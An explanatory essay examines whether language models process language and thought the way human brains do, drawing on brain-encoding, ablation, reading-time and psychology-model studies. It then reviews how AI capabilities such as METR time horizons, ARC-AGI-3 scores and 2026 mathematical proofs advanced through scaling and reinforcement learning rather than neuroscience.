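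TRIBE v2's predictions often resembled a group's average response more closely than most individuals' own scans did. On one high-quality set of recordings, its correlation with the group was twice that of the median person. Noise in individual scans can produce this result. If the shared response has a variance of 1 and each person's scan adds noise with a variance of 8, a single scan has a correlation of 1/√9, or 0.33, with the shared response. A model with a correlation of 0.66 would double that while explaining less than half of the variation in the shared response.

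The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* offers a reason for this success. Large groups of neurons tend to produce patterns of collective activity that look similar across people and related tasks. A network trained on data from many people can learn these patterns and apply them to someone new. Such a network could save neuroscientists a lot of money by letting them try experiments on a computer before booking a scanner.

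A network that predicts brain recordings may not explain them. Anthony Zador, writing in The Transmitter in April 2026, contrasts these networks with the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described the electrical impulse in a nerve with four variables. Their equations predicted the shape of the impulse and also explained how it arises, with sodium rushing into the cell and potassium then flowing out more slowly. Zador thinks prediction and understanding used to come together, and that AI is separating them.

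A stricter test might help to separate useful predictors from good models of how the brain works. *Only Brains Align with Brains* examined relationships between regions of the visual cortex. Suppose one region in your brain has a similarity of 0.8 to the same region in other people's brains, but only 0.3 to a neighbouring region. A model that worked like the first region should show the same contrast. If it scores 0.7 against both, it has missed what distinguishes them, even though both scores are fairly high. These patterns of similarity between regions were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked vision models often failed to reproduce them. The paper suggests holding a model to a higher standard when it is supposed to describe the brain's computations than when it is just a tool.

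In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation would have to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, among others, released or began building one that year.

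The existing evidence supports only limited convergence. Language models and the brain's language regions carry some of the same information, much of it about what words mean and some about how they fit together. This overlap is already useful for predicting brain activity. But a model that counts words and tracks position in a passage can reach 39% to 61% of GPT2-XL's score on that task, and nobody thinks it understands the passage as a person does. Foundation models of the brain could have the same weakness on a larger scale, and more recordings alone won't turn their predictions into an explanation like Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse.

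## Do models and people use the same methods?

A language model's activity can predict a brain's activity even if the two work quite differently. For example, one machine might add 2 to each number it is given, while another doubles it. Given the numbers 1 to 5, the first produces 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the second produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between these outputs is exactly 1 because both rise in a straight line. Both machines also give the same answer, 4, for the number 2.

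You could tell the machines apart by giving them an input for which their answers clearly differ. Given 50, the adding machine returns 52 and the doubling machine returns 100. You could also change something inside them. If each machine stores a 2 and you change it to a 3, the adding machine's answer for 50 becomes 53 and the doubling machine's becomes 150. Researchers have tried both approaches to compare language models with people.

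Ordinary text is a poor test of whether models and people use the same methods. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* supports the finding of Feghhi's team that brain scores depend little on how words are arranged in a sentence. A model could therefore handle grammar completely differently from people and lose very little of its score.

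### Choosing sentences to excite a brain

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model to control brain activity. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to predict the language network's average response to each sentence from GPT2-XL's activity. They then used the encoding model to predict responses to about 1.8 million other sentences, and picked the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

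Three new people then read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. The network's response was 85.7% higher than for the original sentences when they read those chosen to raise it, and 97.5% lower when they read those chosen to reduce it. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the response was 12.9% higher for the first type and 56.6% lower for the second.

Many of the sentences that produced a strong response were strange, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." A typical sentence that produced a weak response was "We were sitting on the couch." The researchers collected people's ratings of ten properties of the sentences and concluded that the response depends largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence is.

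This meets part of the standard for the explanation claim, because Tuckute and colleagues predicted brain responses that nobody had measured and then confirmed the predictions. It is much weaker evidence about method. A farmer can learn which feeds raise a cow's milk yield, and use that knowledge to raise or lower it, without knowing how cows digest. The encoding model predicted only the overall level of activity for each sentence, and a brain could reach that level in many ways. The researchers also got good predictions from BERT, but the brain can't share both models' methods, because BERT uses the words on both sides of each position and GPT2-XL works strictly from left to right.

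The control also had limits. When the researchers used gradients to edit random sentences, the edits meant to raise activity raised it by 57% in two people, but those meant to lower it failed. Many of the edited sentences became something like word lists, which the encoding model had not been trained on.

### Switching off the brain-like parts

Ablation, or switching off parts of a model, can show whether the parts that resemble a brain contribute to the model's performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Llama 3.1 70B, the model they studied most closely, has 5,120 heads.

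People saw seven icons and chose the eighth to complete the pattern. After a sequence of the form AAABAAA, the right choice was B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity each time their eyes settled on an icon. The models completed patterns of words or symbols instead, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk".

The eight patterns made 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much people's brain responses to the two patterns differed and how much each head's outputs differed. A head counted as brain-like if the two sets of differences were similar. The researchers also scored each head on how much it raised the probability of the right answer, and on how consistently it represented the pattern across English words, German words and symbols. Then they switched off heads in order of each score and compared the damage with the damage from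 switching off the same number at random.

| Heads switched off first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain signal | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attend most to repeated items | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
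| Attend most to the odd one out | 0.3 points or less | – |

The correlation between how brain-like an attention head was and its effect on the answer was close to zero, averaging 0.017 and never exceeding 0.08 in any model.

The heads in the top row of the table were bound to matter most, since Pinier and colleagues chose them by estimating their effect on the answer. Random removal is a fairer comparison, and by that standard the brain-like heads contributed something in 15 of the 17 models. In every model, the heads that attend to the odd one out concentrated on the same items that people looked at. Yet switching off 800 of them in Llama 3.1 70B only lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while switching off 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. These heads seem to attend to the same items as people without contributing much to the answer.

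The brain activity in the experiment, recorded at the front of the scalp just after an eye movement, may reflect looking as much as reasoning, and 28 comparisons are not many. Other attention heads may also have compensated for the ones the researchers switched off. Pinier's team mention a 2025 experiment by AlKhamissi and others that found the opposite. Units that responded more to language than to other material were important for the model's performance and matched the brain better than random units did. Brain-like parts may therefore matter more for processing language in general than for solving a puzzle.

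### Swapping who did what to whom

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) describes the *eLife* experiment on word order that Dolan reported. The researchers began with sentences such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". They then changed a word, added details or swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a powerful scanner.

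As with "the dog bit the man" and its reverse, a method that only adds up word meanings can barely tell the two cameraman sentences apart, but one that records who did what can easily. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and compared that with the similarity in various models. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table covers the 918 pairs whose sentences share many of their words.

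| Method | Correlation with brain responses | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Diagram of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | – | 0.838 |

The transformers correlated negatively with the brain because they tended to represent the swapped sentences as close in meaning, while the brain responses to those sentences were further apart. When the researchers included all 5,778 pairs, every method correlated positively with the brain, and the differences between methods were small. Most of those pairs have few words in common, so a method can distinguish them by vocabulary alone. The same is true of most text in earlier brain studies.

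Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine roles and word meanings into one representation of a sentence as the brain does. They don't conclude that language models can't identify who did what. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than any other method's, and the method that best matched the brain used GPT-4 to identify each word's role.

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from models alone. In the four models tested, the similarity between the overall representations of two sentences didn't depend on whether the same person performed the action in both. Some attention heads reliably tracked these roles, so the information was present but had little influence on the overall representation.

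The brain comparison has a serious problem, though, because people's own ratings had almost zero correlation with the brain responses. By this measure, human judgement also fails to match the human brain. Fodor's team suspect that the two tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. All the correlations with the brain are also small, and most of the transformers were older or smaller than today's leading models. The ranking of the methods is informative, but the experiment is far from conclusive about transformers.

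### Easing off at the end of a phrase

Training penalises a language model for every token it predicts badly, wherever the token falls in the sentence. But Nai Ding, a neuroscientist at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 that brains put less effort into predicting the first word of a phrase than the words inside it.

*Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025), a conference summary, describes three experiments that recorded the magnetic fields produced by people's brains. The researchers measured how strongly the brain responded when a morpheme (the smallest unit of meaning, such as "un" or "happy") was hard to predict. The response to surprise was significantly stronger inside a phrase than across a phrase boundary, such as the one between "coat" and "missed" in "The woman in the red coat missed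 her train". It also depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes placed on the brains of people listening to English stories confirmed the pattern.

Ding explains this as a way to save memory. In an interview for IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, he says the brain compresses a finished phrase into a single representation, which takes resources it would otherwise spend predicting the next word. His co-author's institute, ESI (2026), describes the result as a compromise between the quality of prediction and the effort it takes.

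Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric at the University of Waterloo, suggests a simpler interpretation in the same article, that people are more open about what might follow once a phrase is over. On either interpretation, people don't seem to aim for the best possible prediction of every word, which language models are trained to make. This counts against the strongest version of convergence, in which the brain is also a next-word predictor.

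Language models may also compress what they read. Curt Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that language models gather information about the mood of a passage at its commas and full stops, without being explicitly trained to do so. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain's apparent prediction happens before a word arrives and how much is a reaction to words already processed.

### Why larger models fit reading times worse

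Researchers can also check whether a word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word, predicts how long people spend reading it. Among early, small models, those that predicted text better generally predicted reading times better too. With larger models the trend reversed, and the smallest GPT-2 often predicted reading times better than far larger models did.

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler traced much of the problem to rare words, including names. Suppose a small model gives an obscure mayor's name a probability of 0.001 and a large one gives it 0.1, making their surprisals 6.9 and 2.3. If each unit of surprisal adds 5 milliseconds of reading time, the small model predicts a delay of about 35 milliseconds and the large one about 12. The delay for a reader who has never heard of the mayor will be closer to the small model's prediction.

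Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, thought other researchers had reached the wrong conclusion by looking only at a model's final layer. They fed the activity of each inner layer into the part of the model that produces word probabilities, skipping the layers in between. They tested 21 models, the largest with 66 billion weights, on 15 sets of human data. The inner layers of the larger models predicted the data at least as well as the smaller models did.

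The best layer also depended on what people were doing. This table shows how much surprisal improved the predictions at different model depths. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at a word (newspaper articles) | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
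| Time before pressing a button for the next word (stories) | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Time to choose which of two words fits (the same stories) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that quick reactions reflect an early stage of human processing, which early layers resemble, and that slow decisions reflect a later stage. Another possible explanation is that inner layers are worse at predicting text, so they could resemble people for the same reason that small models do. That might explain the first two rows of the table, but it can't explain the third, in which people read the same stories and the late layers did best.

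The results for brain waves are less consistent. On one set of recordings of the N400, a wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, the earliest layers fit best with one method of reading out their predictions, and the latest layers fit best with another. Still, the poor fit of large models seems to reflect how much knowledge goes into their final predictions, and is only weak evidence that every stage of their processing is unlike ours.

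### Centaur

A model can also match people's choices very closely without sharing their limitations. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including the participants' choices, and trained Llama 3.1 70B on the resulting collection, Psych-101. It covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices in tasks involving gambling, memory, learning and planning. The training took about five days on a single processor and increased the number of weights in the model by only 0.15%.

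The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from training. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and about 56% for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also worked on some tasks that differed from those in its training data. Psych-101 includes a task in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It handled a gambling task with three options after training on a version with two, and it improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. The researchers also ran Centaur as a player in some of the games, and in one gambling task it scored 54.1 on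 average, close to people's 52.8.

People generally respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose. Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than the specialised models' uncertainty did.

Jeffrey Bowers, who also disputed the results on impossible languages, thinks it is "absurd" to call Centaur a model of the mind. When his team asked it to repeat lists of digits, it recalled up to 256, while people can usually remember about seven. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, which is faster than a signal can travel from a person's eye to their hand. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently. O'Grady (2025) reported the criticism in *Science*, and ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes the figures and the clock comparison.

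The digit test is useful because human memory and a transformer's context window give similar results on short lists but very different results on long ones. Centaur's training included memory tasks, but only with lists that people might manage. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh sum up this objection as a lack of "severe testing". *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

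Binz's team could train Centaur on longer lists until it forgot items as people do. Its answers would then match people's better, but the whole list would still be in its context, so it would be imitating a memory limit it doesn't have. The best use of Centaur may be to help people find theories. In one case study, Binz and colleagues used it to identify predictable choices that a simple theory had got wrong, and then improved the theory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* criticizes the model but calls the Psych-101 collection a valuable resource.

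### Are they our cognitive cousins?

Chandra Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis argue that language models offer a workable account of creative speech. Sripada also makes a much broader case for convergence between models and people. In August 2026, on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he called the models our "cognitive cousins". He said he was emphasising one side because listeners would already know the other, and he agreed that counting similarities in behaviour cannot settle the question.

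Sripada starts with behaviour, choosing quirks that psychologists have studied for decades. People stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" arrives. They remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. They find a green L instantly among red Ls, but have to search for it among red Ls and green Ts. He says models show all these effects, although nobody designed them to.

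Sripada's main argument concerns fast and slow thinking. We recognise a famous face instantly, but we have to work through a long multiplication. He compares fast thinking to a model using what is stored in its weights, such as the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. He compares slow thinking to a model working out a new pattern from the prompt or writing out intermediate steps.

To test this, his laboratory adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The researchers gave a small model, Gemma 2B, the text "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". The obvious next word is "red", but they put a rule before the text that swapped red and blue. They found one set of pathways in the model that favoured the automatic answer and another that favoured the rule. Extra training strengthened the automatic answer. Making the rule very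 long weakened the model's ability to follow it, but this caused problems only when the rule conflicted with the automatic answer, as one would expect in a person with too much to keep in mind.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the model and got changes that theories of human thinking predict. But the same effect can have a very different size. *CogBattery* (2026) compared models and people on text versions of several psychological tests:

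| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, word and colour agree | 92.6% correct | 97.6% correct |
| Stroop, word and colour conflict | 55.5% correct | 92.5% correct |
| Words recalled from a list of 16, first attempt | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Change in words recalled with each repetition | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| False memory of a related word that wasn't on the list | 45.1% | 76.5% |

The difference on the Stroop task was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion weights, so scaling may remove it. The difference in memory is more basic. Even if a model favours the ends of a list as people do, it still has access to the whole list, which people don't. Sentences like the one about the horse pose a similar problem. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen found in 2021 that language models' surprisal rises at the confusing word, but far too little to account for how much people slow down. People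 seem to go back and reinterpret the sentence, which takes time that surprisal doesn't reflect.

Sripada's other argument is about design. Psychologists have long modelled the mind as a production system, which has a central memory and a large set of rules of the form "if the memory contains this, do that". He points out that a transformer, which engineers designed without consulting the psychologists, works similarly. Each layer makes small changes to a running store of information, and each change depends on how well some pattern matches what is already there. If the match is 0.9, the layer adds 0.9 of the change.

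The parallel is only weak evidence that models and people use the same methods. Sripada acknowledges that a production system can express anything a computer can calculate. Two systems could therefore both be production systems and follow different rules, just as two programs in the same language can do unrelated jobs. It is also only a theory that the mind is a production system.

He also relies on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's version of the familiar argument that hard problems have few good solutions, and adds that a shared design would narrow the choice further. Resnik's example of sharks and dolphins is a fair reply to the general idea, and the digit test shows how easily a different kind of memory can allow a solution that people don't have.

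### Which functions converge

The convergence claim has its best support in the early and middle stages of reading, where models and people represent many of the same word meanings and have trouble predicting many of the same words. Grammatical agreement may also support the claim. Sripada describes work by Lewis's group on sentences such as "The problem in the classrooms were solved", in which "were" agrees with "classrooms" instead of "problem". People read more slowly at "were", and the models' attention spreads from "problem" to "classrooms", so both may have trouble identifying the subject. This is close to the evidence the claim needs, which is that models and people share a processing step that fails in the same way.

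The evidence that models and people use the same methods is promising but incomplete for planning and for choosing between habit and a rule. Anthropic found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose a line's last word, such as "rabbit", before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that word inside the model, Claude ended the line with a different rhyme. This shows that the model plans ahead. People do too, but nobody has compared the steps that models and people follow.

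Models and people differ most clearly in memory, since a transformer can look back at every word in its context, while a person can hold only a little and loses some of it. That difference could also be why people predict less at the end of a phrase. Combining words into the meaning of a whole sentence also seems to work differently, at least in the transformers that Fodor's team tested. In abstract reasoning, Pinier's team learned little about which parts of a model found the answer by looking at which parts resembled the human signal. None of these experiments disrupted the same step in a person and in a model to see whether both made the same mistakes.

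## How far AI has come without neuroscience

A system doesn't have to work like a person to be as capable as one, so differences in method don't settle whether scaling on language can match human capabilities without neuroscience. That depends on what AI systems can now do and whether their developers needed neuroscience to build them.

### Tasks that take people a day or more

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their abilities. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes professionals. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

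In the simplest version of such a curve, a model with a horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. (METR estimates the steepness of the real curve from each model's results.)

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models then couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

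The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, because the older set contained too few long ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 16 hours as the longest horizon the older set could measure reliably. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

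The 27-hour horizon applies to self-contained tasks, most of which a computer can score, so it doesn't show that a model can take over any 27 hours of somebody's job. The task times come from people whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer, who knows the trade but not the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it completed a third of the tasks of roughly that length on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

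### Unfamiliar games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new on the spot. It consists of small game-like environments with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported. In that run, the software that feeds the model information and passes on its actions had been adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adapted software raised the same model's score by about 30 points, so some of the progress on this test came from ordinary programming rather than from a better network.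 Even with the standard software, though, scores rose from 1% to more than 70% in eight months.

AI's most famous results of 2026 are in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

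People who work on Lean spent the next day checking the proof. Dozens of them compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct.

Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond what he knew of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians don't yet know how original the proof is. OpenAI had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but the new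 one struck him at first glance as completely different.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. On the same day as Alpöge's release, news came of a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it.

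Three days later, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two quantities with almost the same formula. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula combines about 2.4 quintillion products, but a standard shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

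### Where people are still ahead

A computer can check proofs and programs, but METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

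Work inside AI companies is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

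In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to challenge the benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

At 50% success the gap looks smaller. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon on that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. METR had expected a difference of up to tenfold, because specialists finish familiar work much faster than the people who timed its tasks. Naam is right that agents are far less dependable at real research than the headline horizon suggests. His claim that they are also improving much more slowly is harder to judge, because OpenAI warns that its staff may give the agents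 different tasks as the agents get better.

Physical skills are the other obvious gap. Transformer points out that a language model that has read every book about driving can't drive a car. Waymo's system can drive, after more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, but it can't write an article. So little video of household chores exists that companies are paying people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and do the laundry.

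The capability claim is about cognitive work, so a robot's inability to fold a shirt doesn't refute it. But driving and cooking require a lot of perception and planning, which are also cognitive. Nobody has shown that developers need to know more about the brain to build robots that do these things well, and for now they are mostly trying to get more data.

### A forecast from 2021

In July 2021, when GPT-3 was about a year old, the blogger nostalgebraist drafted *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepted much of the enthusiasts' case, which resembled Branwen's. He agreed that more computation and data would keep lowering a model's loss, and that a model with a low enough loss would have a large share of all human abilities. But he doubted that each affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter. Even if enough scale would produce general intelligence, it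 matters a great deal whether that takes one more tenfold increase or a hundred.

He had read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and thought the larger ones mostly did the same things more reliably. In one sample, GPT-3 summarised a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up in the hospital wing. He predicted that future models would be very useful but "banal". They would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it. (When he published the draft that November, he no longer fully endorsed all of it.)

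When asked for his reasons, he described his own thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces fluent arguments, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. A language model seemed to him to be all babbler. By the time it could detect a bad argument, it had already written it down and had to continue from there.

He also suspected that models stored vast numbers of examples in compressed form and averaged over them, which can look like reasoning. Another commenter, janus, had found that GPT-3's success at sorting five numbers depended heavily on the wording of the request, which wouldn't happen with someone who knows how to sort. GPT-3 sorted them correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, and 76% of the time when the request looked like programming documentation.

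The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong, as the proofs of November 2026 show. Part of the reason was already in janus's comments under nostalgebraist's essay. As with getting all five digits of an answer right, a small gain in accuracy at each step makes a large difference to the whole. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish it 37% of the time. nostalgebraist saw that larger models made fewer mistakes, but he considered this a superficial improvement. He replied to janus that he hadn't thought of this argument before.

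The other reason is that models acquired something like a critic. Since 2024, laboratories have trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, in which they can test an idea, notice a mistake and start again. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models do on 43 benchmarks without this reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes when it had to answer immediately. Horizons measured this way have doubled roughly once a year since 2019, while METR's has lately been growing tenfold a year. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the recent progress depends on letting models work through a problem.

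He was therefore better at identifying the problem than at predicting how it would be solved. He thought a babbler would work best inside some larger procedure that wasn't a language model, and a proof checker fits that description. But he didn't expect the same kind of network to learn to do much of the criticising itself, in writing.

### Learning from checked answers

Laboratories teach this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code that has to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version:

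1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. If two are correct, the average is 0.25.
3. Each answer gets a score, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (here 0.433). Correct answers score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the scores.

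If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. An untrained network choosing tokens at random would almost never write a correct proof. Training it first to predict human text makes it succeed often enough to learn by trial and error.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model isolates the effect of this training. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only been pretrained. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The network's design and pretraining stayed the same, so the extra 55 points came from practice on checkable problems.

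It is less certain whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models without it could solve at least as many problems if they had enough attempts. For example, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 tries. In those experiments, reinforcement learning mainly made models reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer the same year, and reported that it then solved some problems that the original never solved.

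Laboratories rarely publish comparisons that would show how much each cause contributed to the progress of the last two years. Transformer credits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with much of the recent improvement in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says that most of what models know still comes from pretraining, mainly on text. The timing fits this account. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computation. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

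Other additions seem to have contributed less to reasoning, though the evidence is older. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere (2024) trained models with and without computer code in their pretraining data. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, perhaps because code contains so many exact, step-by-step procedures. Pictures made a smaller difference to GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI gave its scores with and without image input, and they were 163 and 161 on the American law school admission test and 700 and 690 on the mathematics part of the SAT. (This shows how much a model gains from seeing the diagrams in an exam, and less about what it gains from training on images.)

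Tools also help by serving as part of the critic. A model that can run its own code or send a proof to Lean can check its work for mistakes without relying on its own judgement.

So AI's progress has come only partly from learning from human language. Models learn first from what people wrote, then from their own attempts and the grades that programs give them. Most of the second stage still takes place in words, code or formal proofs, but the models write these themselves.

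### What came from the study of brains

The artificial neuron came from neuroscience. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built on this with the perceptron, which adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. Every language model is still a huge collection of units that add up weighted inputs.

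The idea AI took from neuroscience was very simple, though. Real neurons send brief pulses, and their branches do calculations of their own. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cell from the cortex. Engineers left nearly all of this out, and they might have reached the same design through statistics instead. Statisticians had been fitting weighted sums to data since the early 19th century, and a neural network is roughly many such sums arranged in layers, with a simple nonlinear function applied after each. Nobody knows how much longer people would have taken to try that without the brain as an example.

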